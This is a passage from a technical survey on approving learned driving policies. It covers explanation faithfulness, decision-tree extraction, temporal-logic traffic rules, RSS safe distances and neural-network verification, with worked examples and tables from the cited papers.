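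Changing the meaning of the model's reasoning moved the trajectory only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. A second experiment erased from the images the object the model had named as its reason, then ran the model again. The paper concludes that the stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. An assessor who reads that a car slowed down for a pedestrian therefore cannot assume that the pedestrian was the cause.

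*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached a similar result by comparing models trained with and without certain information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, while leaving out navigation and data about the car's own motion lowered them a lot. Because this comparison uses separately trained models, it does not show how the text affects any one of them, but the editing experiment does.

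Developers are trying to make models' explanations more faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a score for faithful reasoning to the RL reward, alongside trajectory accuracy and correct format. Training can still trade faithfulness against the other terms, and the score relies partly on another AI model. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead derives the explanation from the state of the planning program that produced the trajectory. That explanation should be accurate for the program, but a network that learns to imitate the program's trajectories and explanations would still have to pass the same editing tests.

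### Extracting a decision tree from the network

A more radical solution is to replace the network with a policy that people can read. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions, each of which usually compares one input with a threshold. Every path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that builds such a tree by copying a trained network:

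1. Train a network with deep RL and keep its estimates of future reward for each action.
2. Let the network control the system, and record the states it visits and the action it chooses in each.
3. Fit a decision tree to these records, drawing more often those states in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Let the tree control the system, record the states it visits, and add the action that the network would have chosen in each.
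5. Repeat the last two steps many times (80 rounds for the video game Pong) and keep the best tree.

The fourth step deals with compounding errors. A tree that learned only from the network's drives would have no examples of the states its small mistakes lead to. The weight in the third step is V(s) − min Q(s,a), where V(s) is the future reward if the network acts in state s, and min Q(s,a) is the future reward after the worst possible action. In car following with a gap of 60 metres and equal speeds, braking gently and accelerating gently lead to nearly the same future reward, so the weight is small. With a gap of ten metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the worst action leads to a crash, so the weight is large. The tree therefore uses its limited number of questions on the states where mistakes matter most. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score,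 while DAgger, the older method it builds on, needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the copy can perform than the network. For a run of T steps, the shortfall is at most about T times the training error, while the bound for DAgger contains a further factor that can itself grow with T. The proof covers a more general form of the method, and the approximation of it that VIPER uses for decision trees does not have this guarantee.

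They tried the method on games and standard control problems, none of which involved driving:

| Task | Size of tree | Reward (tree / network) | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 / 21 | How far the inputs can shift without changing the action, at five states |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 nodes | 250 / 250 | The paddle never misses the ball, after a repair |
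| Pole on a cart, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 / 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a linear model |
| Pole on a cart, balancing | 3 nodes | 200 / copied from a classical controller | The pole returns to upright from a small region around it, in an approximate model |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 / 4,189 | Nothing |

For Pong, the proof for each state took less than three seconds. Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states on a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then, so the difference may be smaller today.

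Applying VIPER to the car-following policy would be a problem because the policy outputs a continuous acceleration. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies VIPER as a method for discrete actions only, although Bastani and colleagues did extract a tree with continuous outputs for the running robot. Engineers could round the acceleration to whole numbers from −3 to 3 m/s². But when the car crossed a threshold, its acceleration could then change from −1 to −2 m/s² within a tenth of a second, a jerk of 10 m/s³, and near the threshold it might switch back and forth between the two values.

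### Training a tree to drive

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained trees directly with RL instead of copying a network. This is difficult because the training algorithm adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it affects the score, and a slight change to the threshold of a yes/no question usually has no effect. Earlier researchers had trained a "soft" tree, in which each question combines all inputs and gives a probability for each branch, and converted it to yes/no questions afterwards. In a lane-keeping task, this conversion reduced a soft tree's score from 465 points to −43,526.

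Paleja and colleagues apply the conversion throughout training. Each question keeps only the input with the largest weight and sends the case down one branch, but the algorithm treats this hard choice as soft when it calculates adjustments. The tree rewarded in training is therefore the same tree that controls the car. Each leaf contains a short linear formula, so its output can vary smoothly. They call the result an interpretable continuous control tree.

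They tested the trees on four simulated driving tasks: keeping a car in a curving lane, smoothing traffic on a single-lane ring road, doing the same on a multi-lane ring road, and driving through a figure of eight with a crossing in the middle. The single-lane ring is closest to car following, since the policy controls the acceleration of one car among 21 others with simulated human drivers. For each task, the table compares trees that have 16 leaves and two inputs per leaf formula against the best of three ordinary networks.

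| Driving task | Tree: parameters | Tree: reward | Best network: parameters | Best network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 125 | 458.5 | 69,377 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 125 | 121.9 | 709 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 205 | 1,280.4 | 3,266 | 1,239.5 |
| Figure of eight | 125 | 1,088.6 | 73,473 | 1,104.3 |

The trees perform about as well as the networks, which is a good result for policies of this size, but the paper's headline figures make them look better than that. The reported 33% gain on the multi-lane ring is relative to the average of three networks, one of which did very poorly. The gain over the best network is about 3%. The paper also reports that the trees have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the largest networks, but a network with only 127 parameters scored 474.7 in lane keeping, more than the 125-parameter tree. The tree's advantage is that its parameters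 are easier to interpret.

Suppose one leaf of a car-following tree handles all cases in which the lead car is slower, using the formula acceleration = 0.05 × gap − 3, with the gap in metres. At ten metres the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at shorter gaps it brakes harder. Since no other leaf handles such cases, this proves that the car obeys the rule that it must not accelerate when the gap is below ten metres and the leader is slower. An engineer can also see that the formula ignores the closing speed, which is a serious fault. At 39 metres the car brakes at about 1 m/s² whether it is approaching its leader slowly or at 20 m/s.

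Paleja and colleagues did not prove any such property for their driving trees. They argue that the trees are verifiable because researchers have verified similar models in time proportional to the models' size. They also show one tree controlling a vehicle among 14 small robots. They had not yet tested whether people can follow the trees or predict their behavior.

### The limits of readable policies

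Trees get larger as tasks get harder. A person can still trace a single decision in the Pong tree, since the largest trees in that comparison apply at most 16 tests in a row. But the whole policy has 385 leaves, and the tree for the running robot has nearly 4,900. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes large VIPER trees as explainable but not interpretable, because nobody could work through them unaided. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a later paper on the control trees, predicts the same difficulty on harder tasks, though experts could still verify large trees and read parts of them. Some of the growth is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

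A tree may also be a poor copy of the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that an extracted tree performs badly when no tree approximates the network well. In experiments by Paleja and colleagues, a tree with 16 leaves that copied the largest network scored slightly higher than the network on the figure of eight, but in lane keeping the copy scored only 395 points against the network's 478.

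The choice of inputs is a more serious limit for road vehicles. All these trees use quantities that somebody selected, such as the position and speed of a ball or of other cars. An engineer can make sense of a test on the gap to the car ahead, but not of a test on the brightness of one camera pixel. A car-following tree could use the gap measured by radar, but a camera-based system needs another network to find the cars and estimate their distance, and that network remains unreadable. Atakishiyev and colleagues' overview of visual explanation methods for end-to-end driving lists no study that translates the whole network into a readable model.

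A proof about an extracted tree does not apply to the network it came from. In the simplified Pong game, a solver found that the first tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and arrived too late. The original network did not fail in that case, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether it failed in others. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the proof therefore has to install the tree in the car and accept any loss in performance.

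### Whether anyone has to read the policy

There is a good argument that approval does not depend on readability, because a solver can check a stated property of a network that nobody understands. Readability is not enough for approval either. The faulty Pong tree had only 31 nodes and would fit on one page, but it played perfectly in 50 test runs, and only a solver found the fault.

Human drivers are opaque too, and examiners license them after a fairly short test. But examiners can rely on long experience of what else people who pass such a test can do, and there is no comparable experience with trained networks. A fault in a network is also present in every car that runs the same weights, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver.

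The best argument for readable policies is that people can repair them. After the solver found the fault in the Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues identified the region where the tree chose a bad action and added one question at the top that selects a safer action there. The rest of the tree was unchanged. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses. Retraining a network does not allow such a local repair. Like a retrained network, a repaired tree needs a new proof, but the engineer can say exactly what has changed, which an authority would want to know about an update.

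Reading a policy and proving things about it both depend on choosing the right property to check. In the pole-balancing task, the first decision tree was simple enough for anyone to understand and earned a perfect reward, but it was not stable, meaning that it did not bring the pole back to upright and keep it there. The network it came from was not stable either, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to state it as a separate requirement and train a new tree from a different controller.

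## Writing safe driving as a formal specification

Every proof about a driving policy, like the stability proof for the pole, needs a written requirement, because a solver searches for cases that violate a formula, which someone has to write. Most runtime monitors need one too, since they compare the car's behaviour with a limit that an engineer has set.

A specification divides drives into permitted and forbidden, so the reward, which only ranks them from worse to better, cannot serve as one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats the specification as the starting point for every formal method.

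### Driving rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. It treats a drive as a sequence of states. In each state, simple statements such as "the gap is below ten metres", called atomic propositions, are either true or false. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and adds four operators for time: next (○), eventually (◇), always (□) and until (U). If v is the car's own speed and u the speed of its leader, the ten-metre rule for the car-following policy becomes:

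□((gap < 10 ∧ u < v) ⇒ acceleration ≤ 0)

Whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is below ten metres and that vehicle is slower, the policy must not command a positive acceleration.

Many driving rules also contain a time limit. A car that has come too close to its leader should restore the gap soon, but "eventually" in LTL would accept a car that restores it after an hour. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into logic, rejects LTL for this reason. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator. Signal temporal logic (STL) does this too, and it builds its atomic propositions by comparing measured quantities with thresholds. With a provisional threshold of 40 metres, the rule about restoring the gap is:

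□(gap < 40 ⇒ ◇[0,3] gap ≥ 40)

Whenever the gap is below 40 metres, it must reach 40 metres again within three seconds.

STL also measures how strongly a drive satisfies or violates a rule, using a number called robustness. For the comparison "gap ≥ 40", robustness is the gap minus 40. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole drive, and "eventually" takes the largest value within its interval. An implication means "the condition is false or the consequence is true", so its robustness is the larger of the values for those two statements.

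Suppose another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 25 metres, which then grows by four metres per second. After three seconds the gap is 37 metres, three short of the required 40, so the car has broken the rule and the robustness is −3. If the gap grows by six metres per second instead, it reaches 43 metres in the same time and the robustness is +3. A plain pass/fail check would not distinguish a car that narrowly missed the required gap from one that made no attempt to drop back.

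Robustness values are harder to interpret when a rule mixes units. If a car nine metres behind a much slower leader accelerates at 2 m/s², its robustness under the ten-metre rule is −1. This value is the one-metre shortfall in the gap, and the acceleration does not appear in it. Robustness is therefore much more useful for comparing drives under one rule than for comparing different rules.

### Deriving a safe distance

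A fixed threshold of 40 metres is too crude because the distance a car needs depends on its own speed and that of the car ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives a threshold that accounts for both. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the supplier Mobileye and expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. RSS starts from five informal rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give way if another driver does not yield, even when you have priority, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

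For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they consider the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect. The leader brakes as hard as B until it stops. The following car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The distance follows in three steps:

1. During the response time, the following car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
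2. It then needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
3. The leader travels u²/(2B) before it stops.

The gap at the start must cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the model assumes that b is smaller than B. Once both cars have the same speed, the leader slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

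Take two cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and lead braking of at most 8 m/s². During the response time the following car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s. It needs another 120.1 metres to stop, which makes 135.4 metres in all. The leader stops after 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 79.1 metres. The assumed braking changes this a great deal:

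| Own braking, at least | Leader brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | Leader stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 119.2 m | 130.4 m | 175.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 79.1 m | 90.4 m | 135.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39.1 m | 50.3 m | 95.3 m |

The policy of Zhu and colleagues cannot brake harder than 3 m/s², so it would need a gap of 119.2 metres. Its reward favours a gap of about 39 metres at this speed. That is almost exactly the safe distance for a car that can brake at 6 m/s², so widening the policy's output range to allow harder braking could solve most of the problem without a longer gap, as long as the policy used the extra braking and the road was dry enough.

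Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is five metres long and travels at 30 m/s, one lane carries about 2,450 cars an hour with gaps of 39 metres and about 1,280 with gaps of 79 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing how hard to assume the vehicle ahead might brake. Assuming harder braking covers more of what could happen, but in the extreme case the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values.

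RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is still too short. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction, and assumes that the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses. The drive begins with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes too short, there is still just enough room for the required response. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies again from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur along the lane. It also compiles the model into Python code in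 a way that preserves the proof.

The definition doesn't depend on how the car computes its actions, so it applies to a trained network as well as to hand-written code. The car-following policy must command braking of at least b for every combination of gap and speeds at which the gap has been too short for longer than the response time.

In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists what a safety model must assume about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. Whoever applies the standard chooses the values, so two manufacturers could both follow it and calculate quite different safe distances.

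### Turning traffic law into logic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no basis in national law. An automated vehicle also has to obey the traffic code, so several groups have tried to formalize its rules. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first write the structure of a rule in logic, leaving terms such as "safe distance" open, and then define each term mathematically. They use a theorem prover to check the definitions and generate code that monitors compliance.

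Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, applied a similar approach to German motorways. They collected the relevant passages from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and combined them into a more concrete version of each rule, still in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Only then did they define the terms and write the formulas. Their rule on safe distance is, slightly simplified:

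□((same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance)

The car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, but if another driver cuts in, it has three seconds to restore the gap. The specification expresses this allowance with the operator O[0,3], which means "at some time in the last three seconds".

The researchers also had to put numbers on everyday words in other rules. Braking counts as abrupt beyond 2 m/s², and a lane is congested if at least three vehicles ahead are driving at 10 km/h or less. In a queue, a car may pass traffic on its left at a "slightly higher speed", which the researchers defined as at most 20 km/h faster.

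More than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from German motorways, were then checked against the rules. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The perfect scores on some rules mean little, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or made a U-turn.

The distance rule was also far more lenient than the RSS example. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² by the following car and 10.5 m/s² by the car ahead. At 30 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 11.1 metres, or less than 0.4 seconds behind the car ahead. Few cars can brake that hard even on a dry road. This figure and the 79.1 metres come from nearly the same formula, so a manufacturer's claim to keep a formally defined safe distance means little without the assumed values.

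*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses traffic rules for roads with separate carriageways in linear temporal logic (LTL). Each rule has a condition and a consequence, and the condition includes the negation of each legal exception. For example, the ban on overtaking on the right applies only if the car is not in an acceleration lane, an exit lane or dense traffic. In recordings of a German merging area, drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The researchers found more distance violations than an earlier study because they included a one-second reaction time in the calculation.

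Comparing formulas with recorded driving also helps find mistakes in the formulas. If nearly everyone breaks a rule, the formula is probably wrong. Esterle and colleagues corrected several of their definitions this way. But when 8% break it, the data cannot show whether the formula is too strict or the drivers are careless.

### Rules that resist formalisation

Some rules are hard to formalize because the law gives no measurable criterion. German drivers may leave the right-hand lane if "traffic density justifies" it, but no legal source gives a density that a car could use. Courts sometimes fill such gaps. The German traffic code allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues adopted that figure for cars because they had no better one.

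Right of way is harder to specify because it depends on what another driver would do. Under the Vienna Convention, a driver who must give way may not continue if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. Checking this requires predicting the other car's movements. Esterle and colleagues left right of way and lane choice to later work. For intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff replaced "endangering" another vehicle with fixed limits. The car must not make a vehicle within 15 metres brake at 1 m/s² or more. It also must not occupy the crossing area less than a second before the other vehicle arrives or less than half a second after it has left.

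They formalised five intersection rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They excluded signals from police officers, pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and intersections with an obstructed view, so the rules leave out much of city driving. Intersection rules matter because the easiest rule to formalise, keeping a safe distance, does not cover most crashes. Insufficient distance caused 16.1% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, while priority mistakes caused 17.6%, and turning, reversing and joining traffic caused 18.9%.

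Even precise rules can contradict each other. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has priority, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge alternately. The traffic code does not make the second rule an exception to the first, and Esterle and colleagues suggest that lawmakers clarify this. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding such conflicts before a car encounters them, by translating each rule into a timed automaton (a diagram of states and transitions with clocks) and running several automata together.

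Designers can remove a known conflict between rules by writing an exception. The motorway rules, for example, allow abrupt braking when the car ahead is too close. RSS avoids another conflict by not requiring a driver to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind, since this could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead. The car can then calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest one.

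In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking rules by importance to handle unforeseen conflicts between them. Each rule in a rulebook scores a possible trajectory by how badly it breaks that rule. The car compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses less important rules only to break ties. If a van blocks the lane, the car may cross a solid line as long as avoiding collisions ranks higher and the other lane is free.

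Under a strict ranking, even the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, so a car might brake violently to regain a few centimetres of safe distance. Somebody also has to decide the order, and engineers should not decide it alone when the rules concern the safety of different people.

### Checking a black-box policy against a regulator's rules

A formal rule is useful even when nobody can prove that a policy obeys it. ROVER, a method from the University of Maryland, tests policies against STL rules without access to the network's weights. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, distinguish between a regulator, who writes the rules and examines recorded runs, and a designer, who can change the policy. The procedure has four steps:

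1. The regulator writes the safety rules in STL and gives each a weight for its importance.
2. The policy runs many times, and software calculates the robustness of every run under every rule.
3. For each rule, the regulator looks at the average robustness, the worst violation and the average violation among failed runs.
4. The designer adjusts the reward and retrains the policy, and the regulator tests it again.

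If all three figures are strongly negative, the policy breaks the rule systematically and needs retraining. If the worst violation is much more severe than the average one, the regulator recommends searching for rare situations that cause it.

The researchers tried this on two deep RL policies, one for the video game Mario Kart and one for TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. The table gives the share of each policy's 100 simulated runs that satisfied each rule.

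| Policy | Rule | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Kart | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Mario Kart | Return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it | 8% | 99% |
| Mario Kart | After starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
| TurtleBot3 | End a sharp turn within 50 time steps | 9% | 36% |
| TurtleBot3 | Reach the target within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% |
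| TurtleBot3 | Move away from an obstacle within 50 time steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain across these figures is 39.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 43.8% in the paper's abstract. The reward changes were simple, such as a larger penalty for leaving the track. On the real robot, the retrained policy drove a smoother path than the original, though not as smooth as in simulation.

Some of the failures that remained after retraining were as bad as before, or worse. On the track rule, only one run in 100 failed, but its violation was as bad as the worst before retraining. On the rule about accelerating in turns, the average violation became worse. Sakano and colleagues also say that ROVER does not address how well the runs cover possible situations, or how to find rare events. They call the method verification, but it is testing with a precise pass criterion. The researchers seem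 to have acted as both regulator and designer, so the experiments don't show whether an authority could write suitable rules or whether a manufacturer would accept them.

The method is attractive for road approval because a technical service could use it without seeing the manufacturer's network. To test the car-following policy, the service would need only recordings of the gap and both speeds to calculate the robustness of the safe-distance rule. A policy that follows at 39 metres when the rule requires 79.1 would score about −40, even if it had never crashed.

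### Legal judgement, bad driving and perception

Lawyers may object that phrases such as "sufficient distance" deliberately leave room for judgement, and that a formula with a three-second limit is no longer the law. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues reply that traffic law is vague because courts have had to decide cases with little evidence, whereas automated vehicles record events precisely. This only partly answers the objection, because recordings can be used to check a threshold but not to choose between 11.1 and 79.1 metres. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver leaves the same choice open. Still, an authority can dispute a written threshold, and a court can correct it. With the two-part approach of Rizaldi and colleagues, a new ruling would change only the definition of one term in the rule.

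A car can also satisfy a specification while driving badly. A parked car never breaks the safe-distance rule, and in Mario Kart, a kart that stayed on the starting line would satisfy all three of the regulator's rules. The usual remedy is to add rules about progress, such as the time limit for TurtleBot3 or the motorway rule against impeding traffic. These can be very lenient. On an empty motorway without a speed limit, the rule of Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues uses a suggested speed of 132 km/h but allows anything above about 78 km/h. Writing a rule for every kind of bad driving would be impractical, and it may not be necessary. The specification can set the limits that matter for safety, and the reward can encourage comfortable and efficient driving within them. Testers should then also measure violations relative to the time a rule's condition applied, as Esterle and colleagues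 do, because a policy that rarely meets the condition has few chances to break the rule.

The hardest problem is that the formulas refer to objects on the road, while the car has only sensor data. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian ahead" in terms of camera pixels, although a gap in metres is easy to put into a formula. The formalised traffic rules avoid this problem by assuming that other software has already identified the vehicles, lanes and signs. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors with a known limit. If the radar may overestimate the leader's speed by up to 1 m/s, the safe distance in the example grows from 79.1 to 82.8 metres.

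No safety margin helps when the software misses an object, because the software cannot calculate a gap to something it has not detected. The motorway rules partly address this by limiting speed so that the car can stop within its field of view. This covers a stationary vehicle beyond the range of the sensors, but not a pedestrian in plain view whom the detector fails to recognise. A policy could provably obey every rule about the objects it receives as input and still hit that pedestrian, so the proof has to be accompanied by separate evidence of how often the detector fails.

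## Proving properties of the policy network

The car-following policy receives three numbers, so an engineer can analyze what the network does with them without considering how the car measured them. The simplest analysis checks a single decision. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, and it has the most mature tools.

A verifier has to determine whether the network f maps any input in a set X to an unsafe output. The specification defines the set Y of unsafe outputs. For example, X could contain every combination of a gap between 10 and 40 metres, an own speed between 25 and 30 m/s and a lead speed between 15 and 20 m/s. If the specification requires braking at 2 m/s² or harder in all these cases, Y contains every acceleration above −2 m/s².

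One approach searches the input set X algebraically for a violation, excluding parts of X until it finds a violation or nothing is left. Another passes the whole of X through the network at once and calculates an over-approximation R, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones.

If R and Y do not overlap, the property holds. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to an unsafe output. If they overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of outputs that the network never produces. In defining this approach, Marzari and colleagues give only the condition for a certain violation, which is that R lies inside Y.

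A verifier is sound if it never labels an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A verifier that calculates R once and stops is sound but incomplete.

### A proof by hand

A made-up network with two hidden units is small enough to verify on paper. Suppose x₁ is a scaled closing speed and x₂ a scaled measure of how near the leader is, with 1 as the most dangerous value of each. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function in the car-following policy's hidden units, which turns negative values into zero. The network calculates

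h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

a = 1 − h₁ + h₂

The car must brake, so a must be below zero, whenever both inputs are between 0.8 and 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 1.6 and 2, so h₁ is between 1.1 and 1.5.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2.
3. The acceleration a is therefore at least 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 1.1 + 0.2 = 0.1.

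The upper limit is above zero, so this calculation doesn't prove the property. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe ignoring how quantities depend on each other as the main weakness of intervals.

Treating the two states of h₂ separately solves the problem. The first unit is always active here, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a = 1.5 − 2x₂, which is at most −0.1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and a = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at most −0.1. These are the only two cases, so this proves that the car always brakes here.

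### Why larger networks are hard

Only h₂ had to be split into cases, because h₁ was active for every input in X. With n undecided units, up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive are possible, and each is a separate linear problem. Ten units give 1,024 combinations and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations cannot occur (at most 4,526 of the billion can in the car-following policy), but the verifier has to determine which ones.

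The running time of any method will probably grow exponentially in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is always fast. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each letter in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" true or false so that every clause holds.

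In the network, each letter becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. One unit per clause calculates

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where the q's are the three terms of the clause. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, so for a puzzle with 50 clauses, an output of 50 is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

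Each input must also be exactly 0 or 1. The condition printed in the paper allows 0.5, but requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each input x repairs the step, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

The theorem concerns the worst case. A network trained to follow a car was not designed to encode a hard combinatorial problem, and practical verifiers depend on determining whether most units are active or inactive without splitting into cases.

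### Searching for a violation with a constraint solver

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to networks with ReLU units. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes its strategy as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLU constraints lazily. In the small example, Reluplex would look for an input with a ≥ 0, and the search could go like this:

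1. Ignore for the moment that h₂ depends on x₁ − x₂. The values x₁ = x₂ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.1 give a = 0, which would be a violation.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is zero, so h₂ should be zero too. Raising x₁ to 0.9 makes h₂ = 0.1 correct but lowers a to −0.1.
3. Raising h₂ to 0.2 brings a back to zero and makes h₂ wrong again.
4. After several such repairs, split. If the unit is active, a ≥ 0 requires x₂ ≤ 0.75. If it is inactive, a ≥ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. Neither is possible when both inputs are at least 0.8, so no violation exists.

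The Reluplex implementation splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on every quantity, which often settles units without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. They also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties of aircraft networks, allowing four hours per property. The best solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

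Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete. When a property fails, a solver of this kind returns a specific input that violates it. For a car-following policy, this input would be a gap and two speeds, which an engineer can enter directly into the simulator.

### Tighter bounds and branching

The other family of verifiers improves on the interval calculation. Its best-known member, α,β-CROWN, replaces the fixed limits on each unit with straight lines. For x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, the output of the second unit never exceeds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line into the formula for a gives

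a ≤ 1.6 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≤ 0

The line preserves h₂'s dependence on the inputs, so the upper bound on a falls from 0.1 to 0. The rule requires a to be below zero, so this bound is still slightly too high, and the verifier has to split the unit as before.

The letters α and β stand for two refinements. When a calculation needs a lower line for an undecided unit, any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the α refinement searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. The β refinement adds the condition from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, to the bound calculation. The verifier discards every branch that the new bounds prove safe and splits the rest again, using graphics processors to handle many branches at once. With exhaustive splitting, the method is complete.

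A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, cutting X into four squares and two of those into four again gives ten pieces, and simple intervals are enough to prove the property on each. Splitting works for a policy with three inputs, but halving every input range of a network that receives 3,000 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

### Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

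The most studied networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether and how sharply to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified onboard computers had enough memory. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

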